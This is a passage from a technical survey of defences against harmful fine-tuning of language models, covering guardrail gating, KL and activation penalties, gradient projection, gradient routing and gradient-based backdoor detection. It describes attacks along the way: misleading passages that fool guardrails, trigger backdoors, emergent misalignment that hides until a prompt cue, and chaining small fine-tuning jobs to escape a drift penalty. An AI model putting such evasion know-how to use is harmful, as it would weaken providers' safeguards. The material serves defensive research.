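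| Filtering | 56.36% | 79.23% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 89.42% |
| No training at all | 75.45% | 90.19% |

The file in the last row contains only harmful examples, so there is nothing in it worth learning. The best a gate can do is leave the model unchanged, and STAR-DSS comes close to that.

Mixed files are a better guide for a provider. One is a set of school maths problems with 5% replaced by PureBad examples, the same harmful share as in the customer's file. The provider had no trusted examples in this case. The other is the earlier mix of maths, PureBad and trusted examples in a 9:1:1 ratio.

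| Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *5% harmful, no trusted examples* | | | |
| Plain training | 5.15% | 4.23% | 32.98% |
| Filtering | 41.82% | 55.19% | 34.65% |
| STAR-DSS | 85.45% | 95.00% | 36.39% |
| *9:1:1 mix with trusted examples* | | | |
| Plain training | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Filtering | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
| STAR-DSS | 86.06% | 97.50% | 35.10% |

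After filtering the 5% mix with the guardrail that missed only 3% of PureBad, the model ended up less safe than after filtering the all-harmful file. This suggests that the 15 leaked examples in the customer's file may not be tolerable after all, at least without a trusted set. Part of the damage may have come from the maths training, since benign data can also make a model less safe.

STAR-DSS treats a harmless maths problem almost exactly as plain training does, so its weights can't be preventing that kind of erosion. The more likely explanation is that it keeps the dangerous prompts, which a filter throws out. The KL term uses these prompts to hold the learner to its old behaviour on dangerous requests, so the customer's harmful examples partly serve as a trusted set. This doesn't explain why the model became safer than it was before training, so some of the difference may be chance.

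### How good the guardrail has to be

The paper reports that filtering lost 22.88 points on AdvBench with a weaker guardrail while STAR-DSS lost only 3.84, but the two figures come from different changes of guardrail. Filtering's loss came when Llama Guard-3-8B replaced Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, raising the miss rate on PureBad from 3% to 18%. STAR-DSS fell from 89.42% to 85.58% when it was switched to the larger Granite Guardian-3.1-8B, which also misses 3%.

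With Llama Guard-3-8B, STAR-DSS scored 90.19%, slightly more than with the original guardrail, so a like-for-like comparison favors STAR-DSS even more than the published one does. The result also means that a guardrail's miss rate on complete responses poorly predicts how well it will work here, so a provider should test the guardrail on partial responses.

Misleading passages also did much less damage to STAR-DSS. With the passage that fools Granite Guardian added to every harmful response, filtering scored 14.81% on AdvBench and STAR-DSS scored 84.62%. The guardrail has already scored the harmful chunks by the time it reaches the passage. With a false refusal at the start of the response, STAR-DSS scored 91.92%, while Deep Token, which concentrates its penalty on the first five tokens, scored 0.96%. A customer could still put misleading text in the prompt, where the guardrail would read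 it before scoring any chunk. STAR-DSS performed well in a test with a trigger phrase in the prompt, but the phrase wasn't written to deceive the guardrail.

Scoring takes little time. On eight A40 graphics cards, the smaller Granite guardrail took 0.25 minutes per 100 maths problems and 0.43 per 100 harmful examples. At those rates, the customer's 10,000 examples would take about 26 minutes, and the provider can store the scores and reuse them in every epoch. Scoring after every token instead of every five would take about two hours. Under the misleading-passage attack, that change raised AdvBench safety from 82.88% to 86.92%, while scoring every 15 tokens lowered it to 81.54%. Training also needs a pass through the reference model for each batch, unless the provider stores that model's probabilities too.

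### What the theorem guarantees

The paper offers a theorem as well as experiments. Let Harm(π) be the probability that model π gives a harmful response to a prompt drawn from some distribution. For a learner π trained with STAR-DSS and a reference model π₀, the theorem says

Harm(π) ≤ Harm(π₀) + √(2ε) + δ(M)

Here ε is the KL divergence between the two models' whole responses, averaged over prompts, and δ(M) is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing a harmful chunk of length M. A better guardrail seems to give a better guarantee.

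Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, shows otherwise. It limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions, and for one prompt x it gives

| P(harm | x) − P₀(harm | x) | ≤ √( KL(x) / 2 )

Because the square root is concave, averaging over prompts gives

Harm(π) ≤ Harm(π₀) + √(ε/2)

This already covers every harmful response, whether or not the guardrail would have caught it, so adding δ(M) can only loosen the bound. The paper's proof derives a bound without δ(M) on the way to the theorem. It then splits harmful responses into those the guardrail flags and those it misses, applies that bound to the flagged ones, and adds δ(M) for the missed ones, even though that bound already covers them.

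The guardrail could still be useful for keeping ε small, since it decides where the KL penalty applies. The paper has a lemma for this, but the lemma divides the training loss by λ times the smallest value of 1 − V. With λ = 0.5, a single chunk with V = 0.99 multiplies the loss by 200, and any file with good examples will contain such chunks. The proof also treats the divergence on the customer's responses as the divergence on the learner's own, and the two can differ a lot.

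Even with ε known, the guarantee is useful only when ε is small. At ε = 0.5 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), √(2ε) equals 1, so the theorem limits the rise in harm only to 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The tighter version reaches that limit at ε = 2. For the learner whose compliance rose 49 points, from 1% to 50%, the divergence was at least 1.61, so even the tighter bound allows a rise of 90 points.

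To guarantee a rise of at most five points, a provider would need ε below 0.005 even with the tighter version. For a 200-token response, that averages less than 0.000025 nats per token. Raising λ to force the learner closer is not a reliable solution. In the 5% mix, raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered AdvBench safety from 95.00% to 82.12%.

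## Hold the learner close to a trusted reference

STAR-DSS needs a guardrail to determine where the learner should imitate the customer's data and where it should stay close to the reference model. A regulariser doesn't require that decision, so it can also work on files that look clean enough to pass a filter. It adds one term to the loss, βR in the update equation, which grows as the learner drifts from trusted behaviour. R can compare the learner's next-token probabilities or internal activations with the reference model's, or it can be the learner's loss on safe examples mixed into the training data.

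### Whose prompts the penalty covers

A provider can compute a KL penalty on the customer's examples or on prompts of its own. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the version that uses the customer's examples:

loss = CE + λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), with both terms computed on the customer's data

This needs no trusted set. With a LoRA adapter, it doesn't need a second model in memory either, because switching the adapter off turns the learner back into the reference model.

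The drawback is that both terms act on the same tokens. Suppose the reference model gives one of the customer's tokens probability q. At the start of training, the cross-entropy on that token is log(1/q) and the KL divergence is zero. If the learner's probability for the token rises to 1, the cross-entropy falls to zero and the divergence rises to log(1/q). The penalty therefore cancels a fraction λ of the reduction in cross-entropy, whether the token belongs to a bomb recipe or an invoice code.

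*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) computes the penalty on the defender's own prompts instead:

R(θ) = average over trusted prompts x of KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

The learner can change freely on invoices as long as its answers to the trusted prompts stay the same. The provider needs a set of dangerous prompts but no written answers. The paper argues that this works better than training on a stock refusal, because the learner has to match the reference model's probabilities for every possible token, not just the tokens of one refusal. Like the KL term in STAR-DSS, the penalty has no effect at the first step. *Two to Tango* (2026) uses the same quantity to choose training data, so it starts with a short warm-up on the task alone.

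Penalising drift on trusted prompts is closely related to mixing in safe examples. If the reference model itself writes the safe responses, the learner's expected loss on them is

E[ −log π(y | x) ] = KL(π₀ ‖ π) + H(π₀)

where H, the entropy of the reference model's responses, doesn't depend on the learner. On average, the two methods have the same gradient. They differ in practice because a sampled response shows the learner only one token at each position, and because the safe responses often come from another source.

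That difference can be large. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the misbehaviour from spreading beyond medicine. They had about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off than either, and only DPO did about as well.

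The trusted prompts also have to resemble the situations the provider wants to protect. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model learned to agree with users, even when they gave wrong answers on other subjects. Trusted examples that corrected users on divisor problems stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems, but examples from more distant subjects did not.

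They saw a similar pattern in a toy task, in which a model learned to name a colour for each combination of a trigger word and a point. When they reversed the colours for words such as "happy", accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category usually restored accuracy on little beyond that word. Adding examples for five words from one category often restored accuracy on other categories too, though words for negative emotions recovered slowly. A provider with a limited budget should therefore probably vary its prompts before adding more of the same kind.

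*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) concentrates the KL penalty on tokens that matter for safety so that it interferes less with the rest.

### Penalising changes in activations

A provider can also penalise changes in the learner's internal activations or weights, but the total change is a poor measure of safety. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights stayed near 0.9, yet the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Learning a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. When they limited the change in activations instead, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 with almost no further drift.

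Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), penalises a much more specific change. For each of K dangerous prompts, it stores the reference model's activations h₀ at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. During training it adds

R(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ h(xₖ) − h₀(xₖ) ‖²

The model scores every possible next token by multiplying these activations, h, by a fixed vector for that token. If h stays the same, so do the probabilities for the first token of the response.

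The main test trained Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, using files in which 10% of the examples were harmful. After 20 epochs, the average harmful score was 70.7 with plain training and 5.7 with SBR using eight prompts. SBR did not reduce task accuracy. On one of the tasks, a single prompt cut the score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues think this works because the aligned model's final activations for dangerous prompts are much closer to one another than to those for harmless prompts.

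Penalising changes at layer 2 left the harmful score at 76.8, and penalising them at layer 30 left it at 55.9. Only penalising changes at the last layer, layer 32, brought the score down to 5.8. Later layers can apparently undo what an earlier penalty protects.

Dangerous behaviour can also return while the model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models until they complied with at least 97% of harmful requests on one benchmark. A simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the models' late-layer activations.

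### Refusals that turn into compliance

SBR protects only the start of a response, and a model that starts by refusing may still go on to comply. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples, gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped them by how likely the model was to begin with a refusal.

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Responses that refused, then complied |
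|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the top group, more than two-thirds of the responses turned harmful. This result comes from one model after one kind of training, but it suggests that reading only the first few words of the defended model's answers is a poor way to test a defence.

Their defence, SafeHold, therefore protects both the opening and the rest of the refusal. Before training, the provider picks eight harmful prompts, writes one standard refusal and stores the reference model's probabilities for the first token of its response to each prompt. Every training step then minimises

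loss = CE(customer's example) + 0.6 · R_first + 1.0 · R_refusal

R_first is the KL divergence between the learner's and the reference model's first-token probabilities, averaged over the eight prompts. R_refusal is the average cross-entropy on every token of the standard refusal. The provider uses the same eight prompts for every customer and never has to inspect the customer's file.

The researchers tested SafeHold on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for two epochs on 300 harmful examples, then measured how often the models complied with requests for harmful code on three benchmarks.

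| Training | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.03% |
| No defence | 95.08% |
| First-token KL only | 71.91% |
| First-token KL and the first token of the refusal | 61.68% |
| Whole refusal only | 43.34% |
| SafeHold | 23.05% |

SafeHold lowered attack success by 72.03 points compared with undefended training. Supervising the whole refusal helped more than the other half of the method, but combining the two worked much better than using either alone.

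The models also ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, which a penalty on drift alone would not explain. In 600 steps, the learner saw each harmful example twice and each trusted prompt 600 times, so SafeHold is partly intensive safety training. This may also be why attack success fell from 36.33% after the first epoch to 23.05% after the second, even though the learner had seen twice as much harmful data.

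SBR did badly in the same comparison, with 73.06% attack success, probably because the whole file was harmful and the learning rate was 20 times the one Lu and colleagues used. A provider that relies on SBR should test it at the highest learning rate it offers customers.

Some of SafeHold's other results are reasons for caution. Halving the weight on the refusal term raised average attack success to about 49%, and doubling the weight raised attack success to about 38%, so the method may need tuning for each model. The reported rate of needless refusals was only 2.73%, but the undefended models, trained to comply with everything, apparently refused 58.95% of harmless prompts. That is hard to explain and makes the measure less trustworthy. The file also contained nothing worth learning, so the experiment didn't measure how well a model can still learn a customer's task under this method.

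### Five defences against emergent misalignment

Refusals matter less when the customer's file contains no dangerous requests. Kaczér and colleagues studied this case with four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contains code with hidden security flaws, and the others contain subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each has 6,000 flawed examples, and they trained on 5,400 of them.

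They compared five interventions:

- a KL penalty on the customer's data, with λ = 0.1
- LDIFS, a penalty on changes in activations at every fifth layer, also on the customer's data
- preventive steering, which adds a direction associated with "evil" behaviour to the model's activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves
- inoculation prompting, which puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the system prompt during training, so that the model can attribute the bad behaviour to the instruction
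- mixing in safe examples, equal in number to 5% of the customer's data

They judged each defence by four criteria: whether it prevents broad misalignment, permits the narrow behaviour in the file, lets the model learn harmless tasks, and keeps the model's answers coherent. The narrow behaviour is harmful, but it stands in for any unusual behaviour that a customer might legitimately want.

The figures below are averages over the four datasets for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns come from general questions, and the last comes from questions in the training data's domain.

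| Defence | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Narrow misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventive steering reduced broad misalignment the most, but it also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. Selected safe examples did almost as well and left the narrow behaviour intact. LDIFS didn't visibly reduce broad misalignment at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It didn't slow the narrow learning either, so the penalty may have been too weak.

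The second criterion is reversed when the customer is malicious. In the running example, the narrow behaviour is complying with dangerous requests, so a defence that permits it has failed. Mixing in general safe examples may stop the 500 harmful examples from making the model misbehave elsewhere, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to stop the model from complying with dangerous requests.

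### Choosing safe examples by the loss gap

The selected examples came from WildGuardMix, a large collection of mostly synthetic conversations. Kaczér and colleagues looked for examples that an aligned model finds much easier to predict than a misaligned one does. They trained several models to be misaligned, using datasets other than the customer's, and gave each candidate example d the score

s(d) = [ L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d) ] / [ L_aligned(d) + ε ]

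L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, and L_mis is the same quantity averaged over the misaligned models. The small constant ε stops an example from ranking high just because its aligned loss is close to zero. Ignoring ε, an answer with an aligned loss of 0.8 and a misaligned loss of 1.2 scores 0.5, and one with losses of 2.0 and 2.1 scores 0.05. Training on answers like the first should pull the learner away from misalignment more strongly, because the misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does.

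Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. So the researchers dropped any answer with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

Adding 5%, or 270 examples, reduced broad misalignment by an average of 94.3% across the four datasets. Adding 1%, or 54 examples, reduced it by only about half. Scoring takes little compute, as the researchers estimate 0.7 GPU-hours to score 10,000 candidates, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for the set of 100 fine-tuning runs.

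The advantage of selection was smaller on Qwen2.5-32B. Undefended training gave 30.3% misaligned answers, random safe examples gave 5.2% and selected ones gave 4.5%. With 50% added data, the rates for random and selected examples were 1.0% and 0.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. Having the original model write responses to randomly chosen prompts worked about as well as the other two methods with 5% added data, and it reduced incoherent answers to 1.8%, compared with 7.7% for the selected examples. A provider that can't train misaligned models to score its data could reasonably start with this method.

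Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing in a similar number of safe examples hardly helped. The results may differ because their main set had only 221 unique examples, and a more diverse set worked better. The two studies' KL results also conflict less than they seem to, because Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to trusted examples and Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the customer's examples.

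### When a KL penalty blocks the customer's task

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the defences interfere with harmless learning by inventing an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning. If + and × swap, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with altered symbols. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. None of the other defences prevented learning.

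The penalty did no such damage on questions in Faroese, a language that was rare in the model's training data. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. This may be because the penalty for learning a token, λ log(1/q), is largest when the reference model gives that token a very low probability. The reference model gives very low probability to any answer to 4 + 2 other than 6, but its predictions for Faroese are less certain. Even so, cancelling a tenth of the gain shouldn't reduce accuracy to zero. Some training programs sum the penalty over tokens and others average it, so a value of λ that works in one may be far too large in another.

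Lowering λ does not work for every dataset. At λ = 0.03, the model trained on flawed code kept nearly all of its narrow behaviour, with only 0.5% broad misalignment. The same setting left broad misalignment at 18.4% for legal advice. A provider would have to know which kind of file it had before choosing λ.

The arithmetic failure applies to a penalty on the customer's data. A penalty on the defender's prompts does not directly affect the customer's arithmetic, although nobody in these studies tested this.

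Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning. GRPO alone raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with steering at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38.3%. With batches of safe examples mixed in instead, accuracy reached 91.3%.

### Misalignment that stays hidden or comes back

A model can pass a general test after one of these defences and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this with two defences, mixing in benign data and inoculation prompting. Both often removed misalignment on standard questions, but when the prompt contained such a cue, they only made it less frequent. If a customer's flawed examples all ask for Python code, a provider should also put its general test questions in that format.

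Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tried a different kind of safe example, mixing the original model's answers to questions about itself into the harmful data. They had noticed that most models with emergent misalignment answered "Who are you?" inconsistently, and suspected that the training had disturbed the model's sense of its own character.

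Training GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular artistic tastes causes emergent misalignment, and self-reports worked better against it than ordinary benign examples or inoculation prompting. Self-reports and inoculation reduced different kinds of misbehaviour, and using both worked best. The combination also reduced the misalignment that appeared under system prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. However, at the highest dose of self-reports, which added 50% to the training data, the model learned less of the intended taste.

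The method was less effective on insecure code, and GPT-4.1 still described itself consistently after training on that code. Tagade and colleagues had predicted the weaker effect from the model's answers about itself, but they tested the prediction on only two datasets. They also found that a clean GPT-4.1 became misaligned when trained on self-reports from a misaligned copy, so a provider has to collect the reports before the customer's training begins.

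A penalty may also protect the model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. The penalty keeps the learner at the narrow solution, and training without it then moves the learner towards the broad one.

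A service that lets customers continue training a model they have already fine-tuned needs to apply the penalty in every later job and measure drift from the original aligned model each time. If each job used the previous job's result as its reference, the penalty would restart from zero, and a customer could move the model a long way in several small steps.

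## Change the gradient before it reaches the weights

A penalty adds a safety gradient to the customer's gradient without changing the customer's. If the customer's data reduces safety more than the penalty increases it, the learner still becomes less safe. A gate at G in the update equation changes the customer's gradient. It can remove the part that conflicts with safety, send the gradient into weights that the developer later deletes, or block it when an example's gradient or activations look suspicious.

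### Removing the part that conflicts

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, add a gate of this kind to the KL penalty on trusted prompts. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute g_user, the gradient of the loss on a batch of the customer's examples.
2. Compute g_align, the gradient of the KL penalty on a batch of trusted prompts.
3. Take the dot product of the two. If it is negative, they conflict: a step that lowers the customer's loss would raise the penalty. In that case, project g_user onto the directions at right angles to g_align.
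4. Update the weights with the projected gradient plus ρ g_align, where ρ is the penalty's weight.

The projection is

g′_user = g_user − [ (g_user · g_align) / ‖g_align‖² ] g_align

For example, a model with two weights might have the gradients g_user = (2, −1) and g_align = (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so they conflict. The squared length of g_align is 10, so the program adds a tenth of g_align to g_user and gets (2.1, −0.7). The dot product of this vector with g_align is 2.1 − 2.1 = 0. The customer's step has hardly changed, but to a first approximation it no longer raises the penalty.

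Projection is a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. In the example, the final update is g_user + (ρ + 0.1) g_align, so the gate has raised the weight by exactly enough to cancel the conflict. This helps most early in training, when the KL gradient is still small and a fixed-weight penalty does little to counter the conflict. The projection depends only on the direction of g_align, so it removes the whole conflict however small the penalty is.

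The optimiser can undo some of this. AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so it would turn (2.1, −0.7) into (1, −1), which conflicts with (1, 3) again. With ρ = 1, the full update is (3.1, 2.3), which becomes (1, 1) and doesn't conflict, but this isn't guaranteed in general. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, so their results include the effect.

### How well projection works

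The main test trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, for ten epochs on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, with 100 trusted examples.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 34.90% | 53.80% | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| Mixing in safe examples | 3.10% | 37.50% | 22.84% | 94.22% |
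| SafeGrad | 3.30% | 4.20% | 4.02% | 93.71% |

The averages cover five shares of harmful data, from 5% to 25%. SafeGrad loses about half a point of accuracy and is far safer on average, but at 5%, the share in the customer's file, mixing in safe examples did just as well. The reason to use projection is that a provider doesn't know the share in advance.

The projection's contribution to the improvement is less clear. When Yi and colleagues kept the projection but replaced the KL penalty with ordinary training on safe answers, the harmful score at a 20% share rose from 4.40% to 11.70%. Mixing in safe examples gave a score of 32.70% at that share. The 21-point difference seems to come from the projection, but some of it may come from the amount of trusted data, because SafeGrad uses a full batch of trusted examples at every step, while mixing 100 of them into 1,000 gives each step about one.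 Testing the KL penalty without the projection would settle the question, but Yi and colleagues don't report that test.

### Why the measured conflict is so small

Yi and colleagues also measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Random directions in a space of millions of weights have cosines within about 0.001 of zero, so −0.16 is a real conflict. But even then, projecting out the conflicting component leaves 98.7% of the gradient's length, so the defence depends on the small part it removes being the part that matters for refusal.

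On clean data, the average gradients don't conflict, so the method is mostly a KL penalty. Fine-tuning on such data can still make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that conflicting gradients are sufficient but not necessary to cause this damage.

One reason is that the test is only first-order, meaning that it treats the penalty R as a straight slope. For a step of size η along the projected gradient g′, a better approximation is

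change in R ≈ −η g′ · ∇R + ½ η² g′ᵀHg′

where H describes how R curves. Projection makes the first term zero and leaves the second. Near the reference model, R is at its minimum and curves upward in every direction that affects it, so each step can raise it slightly.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that these small effects compound. In their model, safety depends on a few sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning starts perpendicular to them, but the curvature of the customer's loss bends its path towards them. The distance moved along those directions grows with the square of training time t, and the drop in safety grows with the square of that distance, so the drop grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the drop by 16.

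The result holds only if the fine-tuning task bends the path in this way, and the simplest version of the proof assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned. The result is a stronger objection to methods that choose the protected directions once, before training, than to SafeGrad. SafeGrad recomputes g_align at every step, so it can respond once the drift shows up on the trusted prompts.

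### What the trusted batch covers

SafeGrad needs few trusted prompts. Ten gave a harmful score of 4.60%, twenty gave 3.50%, and 200 did no better than twenty. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers an explanation: the gradients of refusal examples lie mostly in a few directions, and the gradient of a single example closely resembles that of a whole batch.

This efficiency depends on the harm being one that refusal training addresses. In these tests, the trusted prompts and the harmful examples came from the same collection. If a customer's data taught the model to give subtly bad medical advice, its gradient might not conflict with a refusal gradient. The projection would then leave it unchanged, even if the trusted batch thoroughly covered requests for bomb recipes.

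Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, protect several directions at once. A judge model scores the safety of the learner's answers to harmful prompts, and the program works out how each weight matrix should change to raise that score. It splits this change into components and checks how far the customer's update moves along each one. Movement that would raise the score stays as it is. Movement c that would lower it shrinks to

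c / (1 + λw²)

where w is the component's importance and λ sets the strength of the gate. With λ = 10, a movement of −1 shrinks to −0.14 if w is 0.8, and to −0.71 if w is 0.2.

The components change as the learner changes, so the program re-estimates them at intervals. It also takes separate steps that directly raise the safety score. Qi and colleagues report that fine-tuned models were safer than the originals, with attack success down by as much as 35.5%. The extra steps probably explain much of that improvement.

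Some related methods alter the safety gradient instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this to protect a model's abilities while its developer trains it to be safe. When the two gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* (2026) picks one at random to alter. In the two-weight example with ρ = 1, the dot product of the whole update with g_align is 9 with no projection, 10 after projecting the customer's gradient and 8.8 after projecting the safety gradient. A higher value means faster progress on safety, so a provider facing malicious customers should always project the customer's gradient.

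### Routing a subject into weights that can be deleted

Projection tries to discard the bad part of the gradient. Gradient routing lets the model learn from bad data, but confines what it learns to weights that the developer can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. It works during pretraining:

1. In every layer, designate a few weights for the unwanted subject. In the main test these were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
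2. Divide the data into text labelled as the unwanted subject, text that is confidently about something else, and unlabelled text.
3. On the unwanted text, run the whole model and compute the gradient as usual, but set it to zero for every weight that isn't designated.
4. On the text that is confidently about something else, switch the designated weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
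5. On unlabelled text, train normally.
6. After training, set the designated weights to zero.

An earlier form of gradient routing blocked gradients as they passed backward through the network, which also changed the gradients of other weights. Masking the gradients after the backward pass avoids this.

The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To measure what each model had lost, they asked how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

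| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the saved computation went to training them on other articles. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. The weak filter kept much more of the related sciences than masking did, so masking is worth using only if removing the last few percent of biology matters.

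The removal was also fairly durable. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology, the masked model took 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, as did the strictly filtered one. A model whose biology knowledge had been removed with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, took only 13 million. A developer who deletes the designated weights before release can therefore expect about as much protection as from filtering, at least in models this small.

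### Why unlabelled examples follow the labelled ones

The best argument for routing is that it tolerates labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have trained on all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the ordinary way.

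This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. If every Spanish story is labelled, a filter removes the language just as well and reduces general performance less.

The likely explanation is an effect the researchers call absorption. The labelled examples build up the model's Spanish in the designated weights, which stay switched on for unlabelled text. When an unlabelled Spanish story arrives, those weights already contribute most to predicting it, so they receive most of the correction and leave less for the other weights to learn.

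They checked the idea by measuring gradients with the masks off. Relative to weight size, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the designated weights than in the ordinary ones. But the ordinary weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. Gradient direction probably matters too.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gives each sensitive subject its own small module. One training run then yields a model for every combination of subjects, so the developer can switch virology on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off closely matched the effect of filtering its subject out of the training data, and it removed more of the unwanted ability in larger models. When the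 data was only partly labelled, the method removed abilities far better than filtering did. Using one run instead of training five separately filtered models cut the cost of training to a fifth.

With Shilov and colleagues' strictest settings, the model was poor at biology even before they deleted anything, because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. Roland and colleagues let some of each subject's updates reach the shared weights, which makes each module more useful but the separation less complete.

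A provider could apply the same idea to the customer's file by training a separate adapter on the 807 examples that the guardrail in Huang and colleagues' survey would flag, leaving it on for the rest of the file, and deleting it at the end. If absorption worked as it did with Spanish, deleting the adapter would also remove much of the effect of the 39 harmful examples that the guardrail missed. But five hundred examples may be too few for absorption to work, and compliance may be harder to isolate than a language. Scale is less of an obstacle, since *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses routing at 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

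### Selecting examples by the shape of their gradients

Gradients can also help a gatekeeper decide which examples to drop. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for backdoors, which are training examples that teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger. For each example, their program does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token.
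2. Keep an eighth of the rows and columns, and find the 16 largest singular values. These measure how strongly the gradient points in each of 16 independent directions.
3. Divide each value by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and compute the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

4. Drop the example if H is above a threshold, which the program places in the gap between the high and low scores in the file.

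A gradient that points in one direction scores 0, one split evenly between two directions scores 0.25, and one spread evenly over all 16 scores 1. The researchers expected backdoor examples to score high because they train the model on both the normal task and the response to the trigger.

The tests covered four attacks on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The program caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and no attack worked on the models trained afterwards. It was less precise on WebQA, where more than 40% of the examples it dropped were clean. When none of the data was poisoned, it dropped about 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of the other datasets.

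These results may depend on the form of the attack, because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so if the loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can't score above 0.25. Answers in such datasets are usually short, and the invitation makes them much longer. The program may therefore be partly detecting length, and a customer's ordinary responses of several sentences could score high too.

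Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and padded the examples with ordinary text, and the program still caught all of them. But this attacker kept the malicious ending in place, and the researchers did not test attacks that directly minimise the entropy, which they left for future work.

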